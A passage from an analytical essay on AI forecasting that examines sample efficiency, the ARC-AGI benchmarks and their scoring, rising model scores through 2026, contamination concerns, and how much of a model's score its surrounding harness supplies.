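Patel notes that labs can afford to train a model very inefficiently because they can spread the cost over billions of sessions. Suppose it costs $10 million to teach a model one accounting skill. If a million accountants need that skill, the cost is $10 per accountant. If the skill is useful only at one firm with 40 employees, the cost is $250,000 per employee, and the firm will probably keep training people.

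AI systems may have no training data for many jobs. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that the internet holds plenty of advice about most kinds of work but few records of anyone doing it. Programming is the major exception, because the code programmers leave behind is the work itself. There is no equivalent for negotiating with an armed group or raising money for a company. Reed concludes that better sample efficiency won't help, since even a learner that needs a thousand times less data can't learn without any.

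He has a good point about an AI system that stays inside a data center. But the first person to do a new job has no records to study. She learns by trial and error, and if she is quick she needs only a few attempts. An AI system that started work at a company could learn the same way, but each attempt could lose the company a customer. Scarce data therefore makes sample efficiency more valuable once a system is at work. Reed replies that developers need a wide range of real problems to tell which learning method is best, so he expects progress to depend on putting AI to work throughout the economy.

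The two arguments apply to different kinds of work. Shared training suits tasks that many people do in much the same way, such as preparing ordinary tax returns. People would keep an advantage where each case is unusual, or where collecting the data would cost more than their wages. Patel thinks even software engineering involves enough unfamiliar problems that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in 2026.

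How much this should affect a timeline depends on whether the forecast is about transformative AI or AGI. Commenting on the essay, Lambert called the field's interest in sample efficiency an "obsession" with AI's weaknesses and said the models already on the way would be extremely transformative without it. Patel replied that the comparison with people shows what researchers still have to solve before AGI (Dwarkesh Podcast). Both can be right, because their claims are about different outcomes.

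### How to tell if the gap is closing

In November 2026 Patel suggested measuring progress towards general intelligence by how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and by how fast an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. The second would be an astonishing discovery but a poor measure of how much more data AI needs than people do, since no person has worked out general relativity from pre-1700 writing alone, and Einstein relied on nineteenth-century physics and geometry.

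A more useful test would compare how many examples people and AI systems need to learn ordinary skills. Testers could collect 50 skills that have never appeared online, such as one factory's method of sorting faulty castings or one museum's system for labeling pottery. Experienced workers from other factories and museums would learn each skill alongside the AI system. Both would get the same explanations, followed by worked examples. They would judge new cases after one example and again each time the number of examples doubled, up to 4,096, stopping once they reached 90% accuracy. If the typical worker needs 8 examples and the system needs 256, the ratio for that skill is 32.

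The system could do unlimited practice on its own, but its developer could not hire experts to write more examples. Byrnes would object to the unlimited practice. He argued that a program which learns a game's rules from 100 real games and then simulates 40 million has still needed 40 million games, and that this matters when comparing it with a brain. But an employer who has only 10 examples cares mainly about how much the system can learn from them. The testers should separately publish how much computing the system used, so that readers can make either comparison.

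A median ratio of 2 or less would mean the gap had closed for most practical purposes, provided no skill still had a ratio in the hundreds. A fall from 100 to 10 would also be a clear signpost, even though people would still need less data. BabyLM could supply a second measure by testing whether a model trained from scratch on a single pass through 100 million words can form questions as well as a five-year-old.

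## Can AI systems solve problems unlike any they were trained on?

When Patel proposed his video game test, a very similar benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, already existed. It gives people and AI systems unfamiliar games without instructions and counts their moves. Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, and in November one scored 100%.

### Skill that developers can buy

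The idea behind the benchmark comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which François Chollet, then at Google, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, using abilities that would help her learn many other things. But a chess program may play well because its programmers wrote their own knowledge into it, or because it practiced on millions of games. Chollet said that developers can give a program as much skill at a task as they like in these two ways, and it may still be useless at everything else.

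He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they could not prepare for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. It also accounts for how much the tasks differ from what the system has practiced.

Chollet's definition is close to sample efficiency, but a tester can measure sample efficiency on a familiar kind of task. His definition requires unfamiliar tasks, because earlier practice would hide how well the system learns. The tasks should also be new to the developer. A programmer who has seen an IQ test can work out how to solve the puzzles and write the method into a program, and the score then reflects her intelligence rather than the program's.

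Chollet offered this as a useful definition, not the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions whether intelligence is just efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Forecasters can leave that question open, because if AI systems can only do what somebody has prepared them for, each new job needs its own preparation. This was Patel's complaint about practice environments.

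### A puzzle with two examples

Chollet's paper introduced a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets the first grid of a new pair and has to draw the second exactly. Here is one of the puzzles reduced to a single row, with R for a red square and B for a blue one.

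| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · · B · | · · · R B · |
| Example 2 | · B · · R · | · B R · · · |
| Test | R · B · · · | ? |

In both examples, the red square moves towards the blue square until they touch, so the answer is · R B · · ·. A solver who saw only the first example might think that the red square moves three places to the right, but in the second it moves two places to the left.

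Solving these puzzles requires only concepts that children acquire very early, such as objects, contact, counting and symmetry, and no language or facts about the world. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers should not help.

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly for years, until Chollet announced in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the later games, credits o3 and its predecessor o1 with the first real ability of this kind in language models, which came from letting them reason at length before answering.

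ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle, which raised the average time people needed from about 30 seconds to five minutes. The best entry in that year's competition, which limited how much computing power entries could use, scored 24%. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by ARC Prize, a foundation co-founded by Chollet that runs the benchmarks.

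### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

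The designers also wanted each game to differ from the others. As a rough test, they checked whether one program could solve two games in half the combined length of two separate programs or less. If so, the games were probably too similar.

One public game, cd82, has a container, some paint and a small picture in the top left corner. A player might work out a level like this:

1. She tries the keys and finds that one rotates the container and another dips it in paint.
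2. She dips it twice, facing different ways, and sees that its direction determines which side changes.
3. She guesses that the picture in the corner is the pattern she has to make.
4. She turns the container to suit the picture, dips it and completes the level.

In the spring of 2026, models could manage the first step but not the rest. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had learned to rotate the container by its fourth move and had seen the paint work by its sixth. It never worked out that it should combine the two to copy the picture, and it scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook the same game for one about sand or about flooding an area with color.

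Models also sometimes completed a level despite misreading the game's rules. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

### How the scoring works

For each level a system completes, the score compares the number of actions it took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

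level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for any length of time between them. Because the ratio of baseline moves to the system's moves is squared, a system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, not 50%. The 115% cap keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the result.

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. The score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the system completed. The benchmark score is the unweighted average over all games. Here is an invented result for a game with five levels.

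| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 115% (capped) |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% |

game score = (1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.64 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 43%

The system could not have scored more than 10/15, or 67%, without completing the fifth level, no matter how few moves it used on the first four.

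*VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for these games, describes the official scoring program as applying the cap after squaring, as above. This matches the text of *ARC-AGI-3*, which gives 115% as the maximum level score. The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* instead applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%.

At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important, because in at least one level an early choice could put the lowest possible move count out of reach. The baseline is now the median player among those who completed each level, or the slower of the middle two if their number is even. The new rules, including a higher cap, raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so they do not explain later results.

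### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The scores below are for private games. The last column matters because the harness determines what a model can carry over from one move to the next.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.50% | Minimal; carried the model's last reply into the next turn |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | ARC Prize's standard harness |
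| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% | Not stated |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not stated |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 99.95% | One that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

The later figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not list harnesses. GPT-6's harness can be inferred from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that the strongest GPT-6 model scored 99.9% with its reasoning preserved and 62.7% with the standard harness. Either score would have been a record at the time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came close to the higher score in October, with 97.5%, as did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November, with 97.7%.

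Many smaller and open-weight models remained far behind. In October, Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%. These models were much better at the older puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The squared scoring heavily penalizes slow players, and these models' harnesses are not stated either, but differences this large suggest that success with the puzzles doesn't carry over to the games.

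### Compared with five hundred people

ARC Prize tested its games on members of the public at a center in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They saw each game only once and got no instructions, and half the attempts lasted less than seven and a half minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people completed every level.

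ARC Prize means this when it says humans can solve 100% of the games, not that a typical person would score 100%. In its published results for the 25 public games, which it considers easier than the private ones, people completed 42% of their attempts (145 of 342). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. Results on ARC-AGI-2 were similar. The essay *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimated that participants in that test solved at most 53% of the puzzles on average. A model that scores 100% on the games has therefore done much better than most people would.

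GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because it thought an AI would have to explore much more even when it eventually won. Instead, leading models generally played about as efficiently as people once they had understood a game.

The comparison slightly favors Astra. ARC Prize paid people a bonus for each game they finished, regardless of how many moves they took, so they had little reason to think before every click. They also had no notepad. But the median excludes everyone who got stuck, so it sets a higher standard than the typical participant's performance.

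Astra's notes help explain its success. It invented a compact shorthand for each game. In one it recorded "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. In another it wrote a plan as an ordered list of parts to extend, retract or shorten. It also wrote the rules it had discovered as logical statements. The models from the spring had noticed what individual keys did, but Astra combined these observations into a working model of the game and used it to plan.

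Cost is another measure of efficiency, besides the number of moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### How new were the games?

A high score shows that a model can handle novelty only if the test was new to it. By late 2025, ARC Prize doubted that its puzzles were still new to models. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe giving Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle in the form of numbers, with instructions that did not mention ARC-AGI or any colors. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the puzzles' usual color code, so it had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training.

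A reasoning model can do well on the private puzzles without having memorized any answers, provided they resemble the public ones closely enough, because it can adapt what it knows to tasks somewhat different from those in its training. A developer could strengthen this effect by generating millions of similar puzzles, having a model solve them and training it on the correct solutions. Chollet and colleagues could not say whether companies had done this on purpose or how much it had raised scores. They concluded that AI reasoning still depended on how well a model knew the subject, and they thought human reasoning did not.

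ARC-AGI-3's designers made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different rules. This protects the benchmark from a developer who trains only on the public games, but less so from one who builds hundreds of new games in the same style. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, noted this risk, but ARC Prize's report on Astra does not address whether OpenAI trained on such games. The rise from 7.8% to 99.95% in under two months could reflect better general reasoning, targeted practice, a more helpful harness or a mixture of these.

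Records of play suggest that the public games were not completely unfamiliar to people or models. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played and compared the recordings with published AI runs. A quarter of the successful human recordings and 22% of the successful AI runs contained an analogy to something outside the game. The human analogies included the teleport pipes in Mario, and one AI run treated a game as peg solitaire.

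The AI systems also identified between 7% and 11% of a game's rules before seeing them operate, compared with 4% for people. The systems may be better at guessing, or the rules may have been more familiar to them. People's figure would also be lowered by the fact that they don't say everything they think. Liu and colleagues want future benchmarks to include rules that contradict what a player would guess from other games.

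Even a completely new ARC-AGI-3 game is new only in a limited way. It is deterministic, meaning that the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and it is closed, with fixed rules and one goal. A player can therefore repeat an experiment and trust what she learns. The bookkeeper could not do this when customs officers held the import firm's container under a rule that nobody at the firm had encountered. An officer might answer the same question differently the next day, and the bookkeeper could not start over. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games lack the complexity of the real world and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

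### Right once and right every time

A system that can solve a new problem may still fail at an easy one. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam's 544 questions come in groups of four that require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. The researchers collected six answers to every question from each model, then estimated how often the model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a group four times.

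| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Almost every model answered at least one question correctly in nearly every group, so a low score in the last column does not mean the model lacked the skill altogether. About half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes. Mistakes about what was in a picture made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

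A smaller group of errors, 8% of wrong answers, bears directly on novelty. In these, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one it was asked. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a famous riddle after the researchers had changed the detail the answer depended on. Similarly, GPT-5.5 mistook an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game for Breakout.

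The exam exaggerates how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models, because the researchers did not give people repeated tries or the altered questions. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers removed questions that fewer than three out of four people could solve. If their errors were independent, people would get 16 out of 16 only about 21% of the time, though the true figure is probably higher because some questions are harder than others.

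### Which versions remain

The milestone was originally to solve problems unlike those seen in training, and the best models met it by September 2026. They learned the rules and goals of private games they had not played before, usually in fewer moves than people. Targeted practice may have helped, but a player who has practiced similar games still has to work out each new one. A forecaster who chose ARC-AGI-3 as a signpost in March should count it as reached, at least for the largest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

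The most important stricter version would test models on problems in the open world, where results vary, other people react and nobody has fixed the goal in advance. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation, but a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence of how a model would do on them. A second version would require success in a field that a model's training hardly covered. This would test the claim by Chollet and colleagues that a model's reasoning depends on its knowledge.

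Consistency is a separate requirement, and for many jobs a more practical one. An employer may prefer a system that handles 90% of unfamiliar cases and flags the ones it can't handle over a system that handles 98% and gives no warning about the rest. Chollet's standard for AGI is stricter than any single test. He wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Humanity's First Exam shows that people can still invent such tasks, although the best model now gets nearly all of the questions right on a single try.

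## Does an ability count if the software around the model supplies it?

On the private games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one harness and at best 62.7% with another. A forecaster waiting for a model that could master unfamiliar games had to decide which score to use.

### One model, two scores

The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is minimal and treats every company's model the same way. On each turn, the model sees the game and replies with a move, and it can include notes to itself in the reply. The harness keeps the notes but discards the hidden reasoning behind them. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness ARC Prize used in July also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so late in a long game a model had lost its earlier moves as well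 as its earlier reasoning.

The higher score came from a harness that ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. It keeps the hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and uses compaction instead of dropping old messages. It adds no information about the games. The table shows Astra's score and the run's cost, to the nearest $1,000, at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

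| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

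With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. Even with effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points more than its best score with the standard harness. With the standard harness, it did twice as well with no hidden reasoning as with a little, possibly because a model with effort set to none does its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. If so, most of the adapter's benefit in the bottom row came from preserving the rest of the conversation, since there was little hidden reasoning to preserve. This is a guess, because ARC Prize did not test the adapter's two features separately.

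A fair comparison changes either the model or the harness, but not both. Each row of the table changes only the harness. A fair comparison of two models uses the same harness for both. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model in July, scored 7.8%. The figures that spread after Astra's launch were 99.9% and 7.8%, which differ in both model and harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made that comparison.

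Astra was still much better than Sol. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's hidden reasoning and turned on compaction. With the same two features, Astra scored at least 96.7% on the harder private games.

Much of the apparent gap between Sol and people came from the harness. OpenAI estimated that ARC Prize's average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games, only about ten points more than Sol scored once it could keep its earlier reasoning. This weakens the criticism in The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, which in July called Sol's lower score of 7.8% "scandalous" for a model that could refute mathematical conjectures.

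OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* led with the 99.9% score, and Willison and others soon pointed out the 62.7%. According to TNW, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy used "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. The term seems harsh for this result, because any developer can use the adapter's features and ARC Prize published both sets of scores on launch day.

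ARC Prize now reports new models' scores both with an adapter and with the standard harness, and the choice can change which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter but 70.3% with the standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% with the standard harness.

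### Four kinds of aid

A person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a minute ago. She might also have a laptop for writing programs and a notebook for the rules she discovers. A friend who has played similar games might tell her to try clicking on small, brightly colored shapes first. A harness can give a model the equivalent of each of these, but some leave more of the work to the player than others.

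- *The model's own state* is its earlier reasoning and its record of what has happened.
- *General tools*, such as a programming language or a search command, are useful for many tasks.
- *Notes* contain only what the model decided to write down.
- *Task knowledge* comes from people who know something about this task or others like it.

Only the last kind does part of the solving for the model. PRO-LONG, a harness from Duke University, relies mainly on the first two. It saves every move and the resulting board in a log, which can grow to 320,000 lines (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *PRO-LONG*). The model searches the log by writing code. For example, it can find every move that changed the score, or replay the whole game to check whether its theory of the rules would have predicted what happened. The instructions are only about 30 lines long.

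Poetiq's system has more human design in it. Code is a general tool, but people at Poetiq designed the cycle in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revised programs to solve the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The system scored 54% at $30 per puzzle, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5, the best model without such a system at the time, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle.

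The ARC Prize 2026 competition shows how much the surrounding software can help small models. Entries had to run offline on limited hardware, so teams could not use the leading companies' models. ARC Prize described the three entries that led the ARC-AGI-3 contest at the end of June. The first, The Duck by Tufa Labs, let a model with 27 billion weights write and run Python as it played. The second, Reki, showed a model pictures of the board and asked it to reflect on its progress about every ten moves. When Reki fell back on exploratory clicks, fixed rules steered them towards small shapes in rare colors that looked like buttons. The third, forge, could also generate several possible moves and choose among them, but its best run had all of those extra features switched off.

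Faisal reports that Tufa Labs went on to win the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. It compressed an open model with 176 billion weights to run on a single graphics card, and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. One version also used weights trained further with reinforcement learning, though not on the test games.

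In ARC Prize's own tests, small and open models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored no more than about 6%. The competition used different private games and some teams trained their models for it, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But a difference of more than 60 points suggests that the low scores are weak evidence of what a small model can do with good tools.

On ARC-AGI-2, four teams passed 85%, the threshold for that contest's grand prize. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

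Harnesses for playing Pokémon could fall almost anywhere on this scale. Sol finished Pokémon FireRed with what OpenAI describes as a "vision-only" harness, meaning that the model saw the screen as a human player would. If a harness instead read the positions of walls and doors from the game's memory and used them to plan routes, its developers would have solved much of the navigation for the model. So two announcements that a model has "beaten Pokémon" can describe very different achievements. Even the vision-only run doesn't test whether a model can solve novel problems, since the internet has many guides to Pokémon.

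| System | Model's own state | General tools | Notes | Task knowledge from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, standard harness | Hidden reasoning discarded | None | Yes | None |
| Astra, Provider Adapter | Kept, with summaries | None | Yes | None |
| PRO-LONG | Complete log of the game | Search and Python | Yes, but they add little | About 30 lines of instructions |
| Poetiq's system | Not stated | Code | Not stated | A cycle for revising programs |
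| The Duck | Recent messages only | Python | Not stated | Several ways of viewing the board |
| Reki | Recent pictures of the board | None | Updated about every ten moves | Rules about where to click |
| Sol playing Pokémon FireRed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Little, if it saw only the screen |

The boundary between what the model does and what the harness does is blurry, because any harness has to present the game somehow. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a harness can show the board as an image, a grid of symbols, a list of objects or a list of what changed on the last move. A list of objects solves part of the puzzle for the model, because whoever wrote the software has already decided which colored cells belong together.

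### The case for judging the bare model

ARC Prize designed its standard harness to measure the intelligence of the model rather than that of the people who prepared it for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a future AGI "will not need task-specific external handholding". To show that a high score can mean little, ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying the moves of people who had solved them.

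Less extreme harnesses can also mislead. Before the benchmark came out, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of its games, then tested them on other games. On a variant of one game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with an early harness from Duke. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The TR87 result alone would have suggested that the model and harness together had mastered unfamiliar games.

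A program can even do well on ARC-AGI-3 without any model. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes one that mapped the situations it had reached in a game and systematically tried the actions it had not yet taken. The programmers devised the whole strategy, and the program learned nothing from one game to the next. In a preview of the benchmark, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels and easily beat the agents that used leading language models.

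This matters for timelines because, if every new job needs a specially designed harness, automation can proceed only as fast as people build harnesses.

### The case for judging the whole system

Customers, however, always use a model through a harness. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and then continue from that reasoning, and its own products keep the reasoning throughout a conversation. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions it was not trained for and few customers would choose. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its explanation fits the results. When the harness kept Sol's reasoning, Sol spent less time on each move because it no longer had to work out the game from the beginning every turn.

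NVIDIA argues more broadly that "the model is not the entire agent", citing results from its agent system, AVO. It first used AVO to speed up the low-level programs that run on its chips. In one seven-day run, AVO explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 improved versions of a program. NVIDIA then connected AVO to ARC-AGI-3, where it completed every level of the public games using Claude Opus 5. The same model had scored about 30% on the private games with ARC Prize's harness. NVIDIA warns against attributing the 70-point difference to AVO, since the games, the reasoning settings and much else also differed.

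The usual reply to ARC Prize is that people use notes and tools too, and an accountant who needs a spreadsheet can still do accounts. ARC Prize reasonably answers that, in its own test, the people who tried the games had neither a notepad nor a programming language. By that standard, PRO-LONG gives a model more than people had. But those people could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and a model in the standard harness can't. The Provider Adapter comes closest to the conditions people had, so the 99.9% score is the better one for comparing Astra with them. In tests of paid work, where people do have notes and tools, an AI system should have them too.

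A test with a minimal harness measures what the model itself has learned to do, including how well it chooses what to write down. It is the right test for a forecaster who thinks AGI requires a better learning algorithm. A test of the whole system is a better guide to AI's effects in the world. If an AI bookkeeper with a good set of files can close a firm's accounts, the firm may hire fewer people, whether the knowledge is stored in the model or in the files.

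A forecast of transformative AI should therefore count the abilities of whole systems, as long as people can build those systems for enough kinds of work. General tools and a record of past events easily meet this condition, because the same software serves every customer. Knowledge of one task should count only towards that task.

### Do workarounds become native?

A native capability is one that a model shows without task-specific help from a harness. Both of Astra's scores count as native, since neither harness contains anything about the games. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best and most general ideas will start in outside researchers' harnesses, move into the AI companies' own harnesses and end up in the models. If that happens reliably, an ability that needs a harness today is one that models will probably soon have themselves.

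Chain-of-thought reasoning did follow this path. In 2022, Google researchers found that language models solved more problems if the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps. At first users had to ask for this, but in 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to do it without prompting. Leading models now reason this way by default.

Models are further behind at writing programs to simulate a game without being told to. An earlier harness, WorldModeler, used about 600 lines of instructions to get GPT-5.5 to build a simulator of each game and keep it up to date. PRO-LONG's short instructions don't require this, but Fox and colleagues found that the same model sometimes did it anyway. In a maze game with two blocks to steer, GPT-5.5 wrote a simulator, searched it for routes of more than 50 moves and scored 100% in all five runs. People no longer always have to tell the model to build a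 simulator, but it still needs somewhere to run its code.

The leading assistants still store lasting memory as text outside the model, as ChatGPT did in April 2024. Memory within a single game has improved but still depends on the harness. OpenAI's scores with the standard harness rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November, so its models have become much better at working from their own notes. They still score about 30 points lower when the harness discards their reasoning.

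One difference between these examples is when the information becomes available. A developer could teach chain-of-thought reasoning once, in training, and every user would benefit, but what Leah the Spanish student said last Tuesday doesn't exist until after training has ended. An aid that stores such information can become native to the model only if somebody solves continual learning. Forecasters should therefore expect general ways of working to become native, but should be much less confident about aids that store new information.

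Some workarounds disappear because they stop being useful. Poetiq's 54% on ARC-AGI-2 was impressive in late 2025, but Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% by July 2026. Tufa Labs told ARC Prize that its hand-built tools made The Duck's model play worse than when it improvised.

Models may also start to build their own harnesses. momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, compared banning harnesses from ARC-AGI-3 to banning chain-of-thought reasoning from the first ARC puzzles, and predicted that the benchmark would become trivial once developers trained models to "self-harness" at the start of any task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found clear benefits on ARC-AGI-3 when an agent could modify its harness as it played, compared with using a fixed one. But people still make many of the choices. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness that revises itself during play,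 to which its developers added a five-point scale for how well the model had confirmed each rule it remembered, to stop weakly supported guesses from dominating its decisions.

### Four tests for any aid

The simplest test is to remove the aid and see what happens. Fox and colleagues did this thoroughly with GPT-5.5 on the 25 public games.

| What the model had | Average score |
|---|---|
| All the usual tools, but no log | 24.0% |
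| The log, and a tool for reading files | 23.1% |
| The log, and a tool for searching it | 27.2% |
| The log, search and Python | 38.3% |
| The log and all the usual tools | 41.2% |

The log didn't help a model that could only read it, and the tools helped much less without the log. The gain came from the combination, so no fixed share of the points can be credited to the log alone. Notes mattered less. When the researchers erased the model's other files before every turn, its score fell by only half a point with the log, but by four points without it.

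If removing an aid doesn't change the score, the model has the ability without it. If the score drops sharply, testers should find out whether the model lost an ability or just information that a person would have had. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that testers can't tell from a final score which capability produced it. It suggests changing the task in controlled ways, some that alter its underlying structure and some that don't. A system that understands the task should change its behavior only when the structure changes.

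The second test is to move the harness unchanged to a new domain. Duke's early harness failed a mild version of this test because it helped with TR87 but not with BP35. PRO-LONG did better when Fox and colleagues tried it on NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game in which death is permanent. Each agent played five games in a row in the same dungeon, and PRO-LONG kept its log from one game to the next. The score estimates how often people who get as far as the agent did go on to win. The log made little difference in the first game. After five games, GPT-5.6's average best score was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, and the open model Kimi K3 also did about twice as well with the log. So the method carries over to a second game, though accounting or laboratory work would be a harder test.

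AVO moved much further, from chip software to puzzles, but with some changes. NVIDIA kept the agent and built a new connection to the games, using several ideas from a harness that other researchers had designed for ARC-AGI-3.

A third test is to count the hours people spend preparing the harness for each new task. If a harness takes 500 hours to build and works for 100 jobs, that is five hours per job, less than it takes to train most new employees. If each job needs its own 500-hour harness, the total is 50,000 hours, and many of those jobs will stay with people. Developers could record and publish this time. For now, the amount of custom material gives a rough idea of it. PRO-LONG has 30 lines of instructions, while WorldModeler has 600 lines, several helper scripts and two assistant agents.

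The last test is to compare costs, because a harness can also raise a score by using more computing. Poetiq's system cost about 14 times as much per puzzle as Claude Opus 4.5. But Astra's best run with the Provider Adapter cost $7,000 less than its best run with the standard harness. An aid that raises the score while lowering the cost has probably removed an obstacle.

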